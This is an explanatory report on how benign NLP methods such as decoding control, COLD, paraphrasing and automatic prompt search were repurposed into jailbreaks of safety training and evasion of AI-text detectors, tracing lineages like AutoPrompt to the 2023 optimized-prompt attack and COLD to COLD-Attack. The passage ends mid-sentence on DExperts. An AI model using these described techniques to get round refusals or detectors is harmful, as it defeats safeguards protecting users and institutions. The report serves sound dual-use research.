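# How benign natural language processing methods are repurposed into attack tools

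## Background: text generation, safeguards and research venues

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science concerned with translating, searching, summarising and, increasingly, writing human language. As language models became fluent, researchers published many methods for controlling their output, including ways to keep a text on topic, hold its tone, force certain words into it or restate it in another style. Parts of some of those methods were later used in attacks on two safeguards: the training that makes chatbots decline harmful requests, and the software that tries to recognise AI-written text. Repurposing means taking a working part of a method published for another purpose and using it to defeat a safeguard. It is one form of dual use, the possibility that work done for a legitimate purpose will also be used to cause harm.

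### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can choose from. LLaMA 1, an early model from Meta, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

At every step the model takes in the text so far and computes a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits are raw scores. They can be negative, they do not add up to anything in particular, and only the differences between them matter. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. In the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives, the probability of token *i* with logit *z* is

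p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature, about which more in a moment.

*Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) illustrates the process with the phrase "Paris is the city". If we add "of" and assume the vocabulary has only four candidates for the next word, with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at T = 1 are about 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1. These sum to 31.2, so the top word has a probability of 20.1 / 31.2, or 64%.

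| Next word | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top two only, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | 3 | 64.4% | 86.5% | 45.5% | 73.1% |
| love | 2 | 23.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% | 26.9% |
| art | 1 | 8.7% | 1.6% | 16.7% | 0% |
| bridges | 0 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0% |

The model outputs logits, and a separate procedure called decoding uses them to choose the next token. The simplest version, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token every time, which here means "light" on every run. Beam search keeps several partial sentences at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that both tend to produce repetitive prose when the task is open-ended. Most systems that write stories or hold conversations therefore draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic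 Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this sampling to throwing a dart at a stick divided into pieces, with each piece as long as its token is probable.

Developers adjust the token probabilities before sampling. A low temperature makes the most probable tokens even more probable, and a high one evens out the probabilities, as the table shows. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one (the last column has k = 2). Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p = 0.9, "light" and "love" total only 88%, so "art" is also kept and "bridges" is dropped.

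Decoding methods give researchers control over a model's output without changing the model itself. Suppose a writer wants a text about architecture and adds 3 to the logit of "bridges". Its probability rises from 3.2% to 39.9%, level with "light", without any retraining. Wang and colleagues say a main reason for the interest in decoding methods is that they work on models of any size and leave the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) unchanged. Users' control over decoding depends on their access to the model. Someone who has downloaded a model can change every step of its decoding, while a customer of a commercial service usually gets a few settings at most.

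### What the control and rewriting methods were for

Controllable generation makes a model's text meet chosen conditions, such as topic, sentiment or required words. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), an early and much-used example, applied it to storytelling, where the text had to fit a fixed skeleton, and to detoxification, the removal of abusive language from a model's output. GPT-2, OpenAI's model of that year, generated texts with and without the control, and four volunteers labelled them as toxic or not. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) cites later methods for setting sentence length and steering style.

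A paraphrasing model rewords text while keeping its meaning. NLP researchers use such models for data augmentation, rewording existing training examples to create more. Style transfer keeps a text's content but changes its style, for example from casual to formal or from technical to plain. It can make a document accessible to more readers, and it can protect a writer's privacy by removing habits of wording that would identify them.

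For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. Of these requests, 45.6% asked for new text of some kind and 6.6% asked for a rewrite of existing text.

### Safety training

A model that has only learned to predict the next token of web pages will continue whatever text it receives, including a harmful request. Safety training teaches a model to decline such requests. Its best-known form grew out of work by Ouyang and colleagues, who built a model called InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued its training) on these answers. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings. Finally, the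 researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The data sets were small by the standards of the field, with between 13,000 and 33,000 prompts for each step. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

InstructGPT was mainly about following instructions. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT by the same methods but also promoted its ability to "reject inappropriate requests", while acknowledging that it would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". Safety training therefore seems to have spread into everyday products in late 2022 and 2023. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe the basic method, fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals, as widely adopted in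 industry. They add that models trained this way usually also learn to react to harmless wording that happens to occur in the harmful examples, and then refuse innocent questions that contain it. Other methods, according to *RISA* (2026), start from human preferences or written principles.

Safety training changes logits like those in the Paris example so that, after a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal score high and the tokens that open a compliant answer score low. This changes what the model is likely to write without necessarily removing what it knows.

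In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that plain refusal training is brittle because it teaches a model to judge the apparent intent of a question rather than the safety of the answer. Their replacement training method, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, rates each answer's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1 and multiplies the two ratings. An answer with a safety rating of 0 therefore scores 0 however helpful it is, and an answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.45. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, the new method made answers safer where the user's intent was unclear and did about as well as the old one on openly malicious requests.

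Safety training is no longer the only barrier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer midway, along with systems that scan whole conversations. A technique from the older attack literature that got past a 2023 model's refusals therefore does not necessarily get past a 2026 product's safeguards. Models that anyone can download come without the company's outer layers of protection, so they depend on their refusals alone. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal into three downloadable models of eight to nine billion parameters. No method spread refusals across a model's components while also preserving its general ability and leaving the refusals open to small corrections.

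A jailbreak is an input or a change of settings that makes a safety-trained model produce output it was trained to refuse. OpenAI uses a narrower definition that covers only adversarial prompts. This report uses the wider definition because several of the methods it covers alter decoding without changing the prompt.

Red-teaming is attacking a system in order to find and fix its weaknesses. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition of it as limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual. But red-teaming is no longer always manual. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks automatically before it released GPT-5.6. This seems to have helped, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor.

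### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of machine-generated text are older than ChatGPT. Researchers built Grover in 2019 to catch machine-written fake news, as *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) recounts. In the same year, OpenAI released a detector for GPT-2 output and put its accuracy at 95%. Later evaluations found much lower accuracy, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

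Few people outside research had a use for tools that detect AI-generated text until students began using ChatGPT. Many of the detection papers that *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) cites date from 2023, and OpenAI released a new classifier that January. OpenAI has since withdrawn its detectors because of their low accuracy, but demand has continued. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers reported using detection tools regularly.

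Detection tools work in different ways. Some are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. Others need no examples and use probabilities. DetectGPT, for instance, makes small changes to a passage and checks how likely a language model finds each version. *Sem-Detect* (2026) explains that such changes tend to make machine-written text less probable, but do not consistently do so for human text. Watermarking is applied earlier, during decoding. In one common scheme, the generator favours tokens from a "green list", and the detector later checks whether a passage contains suspiciously many of them. Watermarking therefore requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model. A fourth approach, which *Beyond Detection* (2026) also describes, stores a model's output and searches it for close matches in meaning to the passage being checked.

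Detector evasion means changing text so that a classifier, such as a detector of AI-written text, no longer recognises it. All four kinds of detector depend on regularities in wording or meaning, and rewriting disrupts wording more than meaning. PAN, a long-running series of research competitions on text analysis, therefore tests detectors on deliberately altered text. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the series ran a text detoxification contest until 2025. The same organiser has therefore encouraged automatic rewriting and tested whether detectors still work on rewritten text.

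Researchers disagree about whether reliable detection is possible even in principle. *Beyond Detection* relies on a theoretical limit based on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is 0 when the two are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap. No detector can score above ½ + TV − TV²/2 on a standard measure, the chance of ranking a random machine text above a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5. At TV = 0.2 the maximum is 0.68, far too low to justify accusing a student. Other researchers, quoted in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, reply that closer resemblance only raises the amount of text a detector needs. Both can be right, because the limit applies to a single sample and slight differences add up over many, though this is little help to a teacher with only one essay to judge.

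### How NLP research reaches the public

Many NLP papers first appear as preprints, which authors post themselves, usually on arXiv, a free server that does not peer-review them. Formal publication happens mostly at conferences, the best known of which belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. Since 2021, a shared system called ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has handled much of the reviewing. Authors submit a paper to a common pool, where reviewers and an area chair assess it. According to ARR, authors can then commit the reviewed paper to a conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept it.

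Submissions to ACL Rolling Review are growing faster than its pool of reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions rose from 10,518 in January 2026 to 17,087 in May, while the number of reviewers rose only from 8,633 to 10,636. That is an increase from 1.2 to 1.6 papers per reviewer, and each paper needs several reviews. Since October, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) has required each submission to come with a qualified reviewer or enter a lottery. Asking reviewers to consider future misuse as well would add to their workload.

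Review may also come too late, because authors can now make a paper public at any point, including before a reviewer opens it. Until January 2024, ACL barred authors from posting a preprint under their own names from one month before the deadline until the decision. The rule was meant to keep reviewers from learning who had written a paper, not to prevent harm, but it did delay the release of some work. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) tracked about 47,000 publications and found that more elite institutions post preprints more often, at 52% against 36% for the others by 2025. Lent and colleagues count posting on arXiv as public disclosure in the computer security sense, and note that many papers on attack methods appear there.

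ACL's rules apply only to ACL venues. Much of the same research goes to machine-learning conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which set their own policies. For example, DetectGPT appeared at ICML, and a well-known paper on paraphrasing and detectors appeared at NeurIPS.

In 2024 ACL's executive board asked each of its special interest groups what harm their technology might do. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, put the question to the text-generation group, whose mailing list has between 400 and 500 members, and received 23 replies. One respondent called the question ridiculous and asked about the potential negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Van Miltenburg agreed that people can misuse anything, but answered that academics, whom society pays to share what they find, should still consider what their work makes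 possible. The respondent's objection is still serious, because a paraphrasing model is a general tool and its authors cannot list everything a stranger might do with it. It leaves open what, if anything, authors and venues should do about a harmless method that may later serve an attack.

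## What counts as repurposing

Ordinary tools such as hammers can be misused, so a useful definition of dual use has to exclude most of them. Writers on the subject draw the line in different places, which explains some of their disagreements about particular cases.

### Definitions of dual use

Lent and colleagues note that "dual use" traditionally contrasted civilian with military applications. EU export law still uses the term this way. According to EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, a summary on the EU's legal website, a dual-use item is anything, including software, with both a civilian and a military use. Exporters need a permit for anything on a long list that runs from nuclear materials to lasers and computers. They also need one for some unlisted items, such as those destined for chemical weapons or for the army of a country under an arms embargo. Since 2021 the rules have also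 covered cyber-surveillance products that buyers are likely to use for internal repression.

This definition depends on what an item can do, regardless of what its maker intended. Taken alone, it would cover even a paraphrasing model, because armies also rewrite documents. The list and the exemptions narrow it. Guidance for researchers in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) explains that many research activities fall outside the controls. Some are exempt as basic scientific research, which aims mainly at new knowledge rather than a practical goal. Others are exempt because the technology is already "in the public domain", which means that anyone may pass it on. NLP papers and freely downloadable code are normally in the public domain in this sense, so EU export law rarely applies to them.

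Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, brought the term "dual use" into NLP and dropped its military element. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, they describe dual-use problems as "unintended consequences that negatively affect people's lives". For example, analysis of writing style can establish where a historic text came from, but also expose an anonymous political dissident. Software that decodes slang can help censors, and techniques for detecting fake reviews can help people write them. Their examples also include harm without wrongdoing, as when search and teaching software that works badly on non-standard language reinforces the idea that only the standard form is correct.

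The definition is very broad. When van Miltenburg used it in the survey of text-generation researchers, the answers included the water consumption of data centres, the loss of linguistic diversity and the social isolation of people with AI companions. But van Miltenburg rejected the suggestion that poor treatment of crowdworkers is a dual-use issue. Researchers control how they treat the people they hire, and calling poor treatment an unintended consequence would reduce their responsibility for it.

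In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) define dual use as the "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts", such as code, data and models, whose makers had no harmful intent. The definition excludes unintended side effects, such as a translation system reproducing gender stereotypes. It also excludes work whose main use is already harmful, and their example is software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend.

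Hovy and Spruit's 2016 definition covers malicious reuse, along with much else, because "unintended" describes the researchers' aims and not the user's. Kaffee and colleagues criticise it for leaving malicious reuse out of scope, but that reading is hard to sustain. Hovy and Spruit give the example of a censor who adapts a slang decoder. The censor acts deliberately, but the researchers who built the decoder did not intend censorship. Hovy and Spruit also warn about the way "other people appropriate NLP technology for their own purposes". Van Miltenburg likewise treats theirs as the broader of the two definitions.

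Censorship is harder to classify under the 2023 definition, which covers only violence. Kaffee and colleagues distinguish violence from sanction, which is harm that those in power regard as justified, such as a legal penalty. A government that censors under its own laws could therefore say that it only imposes sanctions. Kaffee and colleagues presumably do not want this result, since their proposed checklist for authors asks about oppression and state surveillance, but the wording allows it.

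Lent and colleagues describe dual use as a property of a technology that can serve both legitimate and illegitimate purposes, and misuse as something a person does with it. In their terms, the 2023 definition describes misuse. Of the 80 papers they reviewed on attacks and defences in NLP, 37% discussed misuse and none discussed dual use. The zero may partly reflect the sample, because researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to mention that their subject also has innocent uses. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a method can have dual use for years before anyone misuses it.

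### Three conditions

Repurposing, too, is something a person does with a method, but it does not require bad intent. It has taken place when three conditions hold:

- The original work had a different stated purpose.
- An identifiable part of it went into the new work.
- The purpose of the new work is to defeat a safeguard.

The original purpose must be stated, for example in a paper's abstract or introduction, because outsiders cannot check private intentions. The reused part can be an equation, a piece of code, a trained model or a data set, as long as one can point to it in both works. This covers more than artefacts in the usual sense, because it includes methods rebuilt from published equations without downloading anything. The safeguard can be safety training, a detector of AI-written text or another defence, such as a spam filter.

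The table applies the definitions to six cases. EU export controls would normally leave out all six if the software is openly available.

| Case | Dual use for Hovy and Spruit? | Dual use for Kaffee and colleagues? | Repurposing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A translation system reproduces gender stereotypes | Yes | No, the harm is a side effect | No |
| A government uses a slang decoder for censorship | Yes | Yes, unless it counts as sanction | No, it defeats no safeguard |
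| A swindler has a chatbot write phishing messages | Yes | Yes | No, only the output changes hands |
| A criminal builds a decoding method into a jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A researcher builds the same jailbreak to test a model | Only if harm follows | No, there is no malice | Yes |
| A student runs an essay through a public paraphraser to fool a detector | Probably | Doubtful, as it is unclear which group suffers | No, the tool does what it was built for |

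The phishing case is misuse of a model's output, not repurposing, because the swindler uses the model's text but no part of the method behind it. In one of their 80 papers, Lent and colleagues found a risk that attackers could read about a defence in order to get round it. That is not repurposing either, because the attacker reuses no part of the defence.

People also abuse legitimate software without changing it. Lent and colleagues mention remote-desktop programs, which let support staff repair a computer from afar but also let intruders keep a foothold in a victim's network. Similarly, the student with the paraphraser uses it to reword text, as its makers intended, and nobody has made a new method out of it, so this isn't repurposing. A researcher who makes the same unchanged paraphraser the working part of a published evasion method does repurpose it, because other people now have a tested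 method they can use. The distinction is thin, since the effect on any single essay may be identical.

### The history of automatic prompt search

Automatic prompt search uses software to find words that, when added to a model's input, make it produce a chosen output. Its history starts with an attack called *HotFlip*, in which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) showed that a few automatically chosen character changes were enough to make a classifier put news stories in the wrong category. Their stated reasons were largely defensive, because examples that fool a model reveal its weak spots and can be added to its training data. In their test, this training cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69% and reduced errors on ordinary articles from 8.27% to 7.65%. They conceded that the remaining weakness was unacceptable.

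Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, built on HotFlip to find short sequences of words that push a model towards a chosen error on almost any input. They also wanted to learn about the models. One test used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The words they found matched known quirks of the data set, where certain words occur mostly with one of the three answers. The models had evidently learned to rely on those words instead of comparing the sentences.

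A year later two of the same researchers, Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh, helped apply the idea to measurement. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) examines what a language model has learned before fine-tuning for a particular task. Researchers often tested this by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity. But the classifier may learn the task from its own training, in which case its success is poor evidence of what the model had learned.

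Prompting the model directly avoids the problem. BERT and RoBERTa, the models in the study, fill in blanks, so a researcher can write "Obama was born in" followed by a blank and look at the word the model ranks highest. If the answer is wrong, the model may not have learned the fact, or the prompt's wording may have failed to elicit it. A hand-written prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model has learned.

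AutoPrompt is meant to raise that lower bound by finding better wording. It keeps the original input and the blank and adds a few words, which are the same for every question of a given type. An automatic search picks the words that best bring out the right answers on a set of training examples. The results often look like gibberish to people. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and the training answers from the added words so that the search couldn't simply insert answers into the prompt. They then tested the finished prompts on facts not used in the search.

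Shin and colleagues' main result comes from a standard test of factual recall with 41 types of fact, such as a person's native language or profession. BERT's first choice was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt's wording, compared with 34.1% for the best single prompts from earlier work and 31.1% for hand-written ones. BERT itself was the same throughout, and they concluded that it contained more factual knowledge than earlier estimates had suggested. They acknowledge that, where some answers are much more common than others, the prompts often just make the most common answer more likely, which may account for part of the gain.

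A further check used a related task, in which the model reads a sentence containing a fact and then has to supply that fact. BERT scored 90.7%, but much of this success came from memory rather than reading. When the researchers swapped the true facts in the sentences for false ones, so that the right answer was whatever the sentence stated, the score fell to 56.4%.

AutoPrompt sometimes did better than fine-tuning when there were very few labelled examples to learn from. *LatentPrompt* (2025) places it at the start of research on prompt optimisation, which aims to make models better at their tasks. HotFlip also had a harmless use: *OutFlip* (2021) used it to generate training examples that help virtual assistants recognise requests they can't handle.

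In 2023, Zou and colleagues used a search algorithm similar to AutoPrompt's to attack newer models, finding inputs that got past their safety training, according to *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025). Shin and colleagues had remarked that their method, AutoPrompt, would extend easily to models that write text, such as GPT-3, but they had ordinary tasks in mind.

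Melamed and colleagues then used the 2023 method for analysis again. To learn how models process such garbled inputs, they searched for scrambled counterparts to ordinary sentences. A perfect counterpart would lead the model to continue exactly as it would after the original. To measure how close they came, they had the model write continuations of the ordinary sentence and compared each continuation's log-probability after the original with its log-probability after the scrambled version. The average difference is zero for a perfect match, and would be log 2, or about 0.69, if every continuation were half as probable after the scrambled version.

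For the two models with searchable training text, the scrambled inputs tended to use rarer words than the originals. A simple classifier could also distinguish scrambled from ordinary inputs with high accuracy, using a model's internal activity. This could help developers block such inputs, so work that began with an attack may again be useful for defence.

### Evidence that one method came from another

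Similarity between two methods is not enough to show that one was repurposed from the other. Wallace and colleagues report that Behjati and colleagues were working on universal attacks on text classifiers at the same time. If one group had published three years after the other, readers might well have taken the later paper for a copy. Independent rediscovery is not repurposing, because no part of one work was used in the other, so a claim of repurposing needs evidence of such reuse.

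The best evidence of repurposing is a statement by the later researchers that they drew on earlier work. Shin and colleagues write that their search is a variant of the one from 2019, and Wallace and colleagues write that theirs builds on HotFlip. Researchers have little reason to claim this falsely, so such a statement establishes that they knew the earlier work and took something from it, but not how much the borrowed part mattered or whether they could have managed without it. Melamed and colleagues' account of the 2023 attack is weaker evidence, because they did not work on that attack and refer only to a similar algorithm.

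Shared code is the next strongest evidence of repurposing. If the same distinctive lines appear in two projects, somebody copied them, whether or not anyone acknowledged it. But both projects may have copied from a third, and much shared code is general-purpose. AutoPrompt, for example, uses PyTorch and Hugging Face's transformers library, but these are standard tools, so another project's use of them doesn't suggest that it derives from AutoPrompt.

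Shared equations prove that two methods work alike, but they are weaker evidence of where a method came from, because both may use the same standard mathematics. HotFlip, the universal triggers and AutoPrompt all rely on a first-order approximation, which any calculus student learns. Equations are better evidence of origin when they include choices that could easily have been different. *OutFlip* repeats HotFlip's formula and some of its restrictions on which words may replace which, and that combination would point to HotFlip even without the paper's acknowledgement.

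Wallace and Singh certainly knew about the attack when they worked on AutoPrompt, but shared authorship doesn't prove that one paper builds on another, because researchers also write unrelated papers.

A bare citation is the weakest evidence of repurposing, since authors cite work for many reasons, including to contrast it with their own. For example, Wallace and colleagues cite a paper on paraphrasing by Iyyer and colleagues only as another way to attack models. Counting citations from attack papers to harmless ones would badly overstate how often repurposing happens.

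### Hard cases

A researcher might adapt a harmless method to find weaknesses in a model's safety training, then report them so that developers can fix them. Something similar happened with COLD, a method for controllable generation. Such a case meets all three conditions for repurposing, but it is not dual use as Kaffee and colleagues define it, because there is no malice.

The conditions are a better test than malice. Malice depends on who runs a method, so it can change whenever the method changes hands, even though the method stays the same. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) declares that "our intention is not to harm" and compares its release of an attack to the way hackers expose software bugs. The declaration may be sincere, but it does not bind anyone who downloads the attack. A test of malice would also exclude most of the documented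 cases, because researchers, not criminals, write most of the papers on jailbreaks.

"Repurposing" describes what happened to a method, not whether the person who did it behaved well, so applying the term to both security researchers and criminals doesn't equate them. Red-teaming itself covers a range of conduct. Lent and colleagues compare much current work on NLP security to that of "gray hat" hackers, who break into systems without permission to make them safer. Most researchers doing this work have no mandate from the companies whose models they attack, and they aren't accountable to anyone a breach would harm.

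The conditions for repurposing apply to the parts of a paper separately, so one paper can contain both a repurposed component and a new attack. DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, was introduced in a paper about evading detectors of AI-written text. Using it for evasion is therefore not repurposing, because evasion was one of its stated purposes, even if the paper's authors also wanted better detectors. But if the people who built an evasion tool such as DIPPER took the working part of an older paraphrasing method that had a different purpose, they repurposed that older method.

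Automatic prompt search is the hardest case to classify. If the similarity that Melamed and colleagues describe reflects actual borrowing, the step from AutoPrompt to the 2023 attack meets all three conditions: AutoPrompt's stated purpose was measurement, the attack reused its search, and the target was safety training. But "benign method turned into attack" is a poor description of the whole line of work, because the search came out of attack research. Wallace and colleagues used it in 2019 to make GPT-2 produce offensive text, a year before AutoPrompt. An attacker in 2023 could have started from their paper and skipped AutoPrompt.

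The method seems best described as a general search technique with no fixed purpose. It finds words that make some output more likely, and the researcher decides whether that output is a correct fact, a wrong category or an answer the model should have refused. "Attack turned benign and back again" doesn't quite describe its history, because Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted sturdier classifiers, and they trace their subject back to work on fooling spam filters in 2004 and 2005. How the repurposing looks depends heavily on where the history starts. If it starts in 2020, a harmless measuring tool was turned into an attack, but if it starts in 2017, an attack technique also had some useful applications.

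The ability to steer a model with automatically chosen words was public before AutoPrompt, though AutoPrompt may have refined the search and made it better known. The case is therefore weak evidence that harmless research gives attackers new abilities. Stronger evidence would come from a method that was not derived from any earlier attack and that attackers cite as their source.

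## Controllable generation and decoding methods

COLD, a 2022 method for controllable generation, is a better example than automatic prompt search of a benign method repurposed for attacks. It grew out of work on statistics and image generation, not attacks on language models, and the researchers who later used it to bypass safety training name it as their source.

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) addresses a weakness of writing from left to right. A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it. This is enough to continue a text, but not to write a sentence that must lead up to a fixed ending or contain four given words, because the early words have to suit text that comes later. The usual remedy was to train a model for each task, which requires labelled examples for every new combination of conditions and may not be feasible with a model as large as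 GPT-3. COLD, short for Constrained Decoding with Langevin Dynamics, leaves the model unchanged and revises a whole draft many times before turning it into words.

### Requirements as an energy function

The user of COLD expresses each requirement as a function fᵢ, which takes a text y and returns a number. The better the text meets the requirement, the higher the number. Each function has a weight λᵢ of zero or more, and together they give every possible text a probability:

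p(y) = exp(Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The energy, E(y) = −Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(y), is the negative of the weighted sum. The term comes from physics, where low-energy states are more likely.

Suppose sentence A scores −1 for fluency and 0 for containing a required word, while sentence B scores −2 and 3. If both requirements have a weight of 0.5, A has an energy of 0.5 and B has an energy of −0.5, which makes B about 2.7 times as probable as A. If the weight for fluency rises to 2, A becomes about 1.6 times as probable as B. By setting the weights, a user therefore decides how much fluency to give up for the required word.

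The normalizing constant Z is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. COLD therefore needs a way to sample probable texts without listing them all.

Qin and colleagues built their experiments from a few kinds of function. A fluency function rewards words that a language model considers probable in their context. Another function rewards overlap with a reference, which can be a list of keywords or an existing sentence. A third is for gaps, as in "The __ has eight legs", and scores a filler by how probable it makes the fixed words x₁, x₂ and so on that follow it:

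f(y) = Σₖ log p(xₖ | y, x₁ … xₖ₋₁)

"Spider" would score well here and "chair" badly. Qin and colleagues write that "any differentiable function that outputs a goodness score" can serve as a constraint, as long as it reflects what the task requires. A function is differentiable if one can calculate how a tiny change in its input changes its output. Neural networks are generally differentiable because their training depends on it, so a classifier that rates sentiment or formality could be used as a constraint without changing the rest of the procedure. This flexibility was COLD's main advantage over methods designed for a single task, but it also means that the method doesn't restrict what a user asks for.

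### From soft text to words

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, because no word is halfway between "hand" and "sink". COLD therefore uses a soft sequence, written ỹ, which holds a logit for every word in the vocabulary at each position instead of a single word. After softmax, a position might hold 60% "soap", 30% "sink" and 10% everything else. Because the logits can change by any amount, COLD can calculate which small changes would lower the energy. It takes its starting values from greedy decoding.

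It then updates the soft sequence again and again:

ỹ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = ỹ⁽ⁿ⁾ − η∇E(ỹ⁽ⁿ⁾) + ε⁽ⁿ⁾

Here n counts the updates, the gradient ∇E gives how fast the energy rises with each logit, η is the step size, and ε is random noise. If "soap" has a logit of 1 at some position and the energy falls by 4 for each unit increase in that logit, the step size of 0.1 that Qin and colleagues used raises the logit to 1.4 before noise. The update applies the same rule to every logit at every position at once, so a word near the end of the sentence can influence one near the beginning.

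The noise lets the sequence escape the nearest point of low energy, where it would otherwise stay even if much better sentences existed elsewhere. Qin and colleagues ran 2,000 updates and reduced the noise in stages, from a standard deviation of 1 at the start to 0.01 for the last 500, so that the search ranged widely at first and then settled. This kind of noisy descent is called Langevin dynamics. In theory, with suitable noise and shrinking steps, it eventually produces a random draw from p(y), and Z does not need to be computed because the gradient does not depend on it.

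The soft sequence still has to become real text. Taking the highest logit at each position often gives clumsy sentences, since the requirements compete with one another. COLD therefore goes through the positions from left to right and has the language model list its k most probable next tokens, given the words already fixed. From that short list it takes the token with the highest logit in the soft sequence:

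yₜ = argmax ỹₜ(v), over the k tokens v on the list

Qin and colleagues call this top-k filtering. They set k at 2 or 5 depending on the task, and sometimes added required words to the list. With longer lists, the grammar rating fell from 4.38 out of 5 at k = 2 to 3.80 at k = 100.

### What COLD was good at

One of the three test tasks was abductive reasoning, which here meant writing a sentence that explains how a story got from its beginning to its end. In one example, Arnold is scared of cats and later dumps his girlfriend. COLD's output explained the breakup by adding that his girlfriend loved cats. The output of DELOREAN, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, was that Arnold was afraid of the dark, which doesn't explain the breakup.

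The counterfactual story task was to change a story's ending as little as possible after its premise changed. In one story, Tom originally always wins at football and Peyton never gives up. When the premise makes Peyton the winner instead, COLD's new ending has Tom never giving up. The last task was to write a sentence containing required words, such as "hand", "sink", "soap" and "wash". All three tasks used GPT-2 without retraining, and crowdworkers rated 200 examples from each.

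| Task | Measure | Best earlier method compared | COLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive reasoning | Overall coherence, out of 5 | 2.87 (DELOREAN) | 2.96 |
| Abductive reasoning | Grammar, out of 5 | 4.30 (DELOREAN) | 4.44 |
| Counterfactual stories | Coherence with new premise, out of 3 | 1.92 (DELOREAN) | 2.12 |
| Counterfactual stories | Closeness to old ending, out of 3 | 1.81 (DELOREAN) | 1.82 |
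| Required words | Share of words included | 91.0% (NeuroLogic) | 94.5% |
| Required words | Fluency, out of 3 | 2.53 (NeuroLogic) | 2.07 |

These gains are modest. The lead of 0.09 in overall coherence is about as large as the variation between Qin and colleagues' rounds of rating, since what appears to be the same version of COLD scored 2.83 and 2.92 in two side experiments. Agreement between raters was also only fair. When the text had to include required words, COLD was clearly less fluent than NeuroLogic, a method built only for that task. COLD was also slow, taking about 34 seconds per sample with the largest GPT-2. But it handled three quite different tasks with one procedure, and did about as well as the specialized methods or slightly better.

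In February 2024, a group that included Lianhui Qin, COLD's first author, adapted the method to test safety-trained models for jailbreaks. The abstract of *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this adaptation and presents the work as a link between attacks and controllable text generation. The case meets all three conditions for repurposing, and the evidence is of the best kind because it comes from the later researchers themselves. One of the people who knew COLD best helped to develop its use in attacks, with the stated aim of assessing safety.

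### Adding and subtracting models

DExperts, a year older than COLD, changes one next-word choice at a time, whereas COLD searches over whole sentences. It also uses much simpler mathematics. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) built DExperts to keep abusive language out of a model's output and to control sentiment. They too wanted to avoid retraining large models, so they trained two small ones and used them to correct the large one.

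One of the small models, the expert, learns from text with the desired quality. The other, the anti-expert, learns from text with the opposite quality. At each step all three models score every possible next token, and the method combines the scores:

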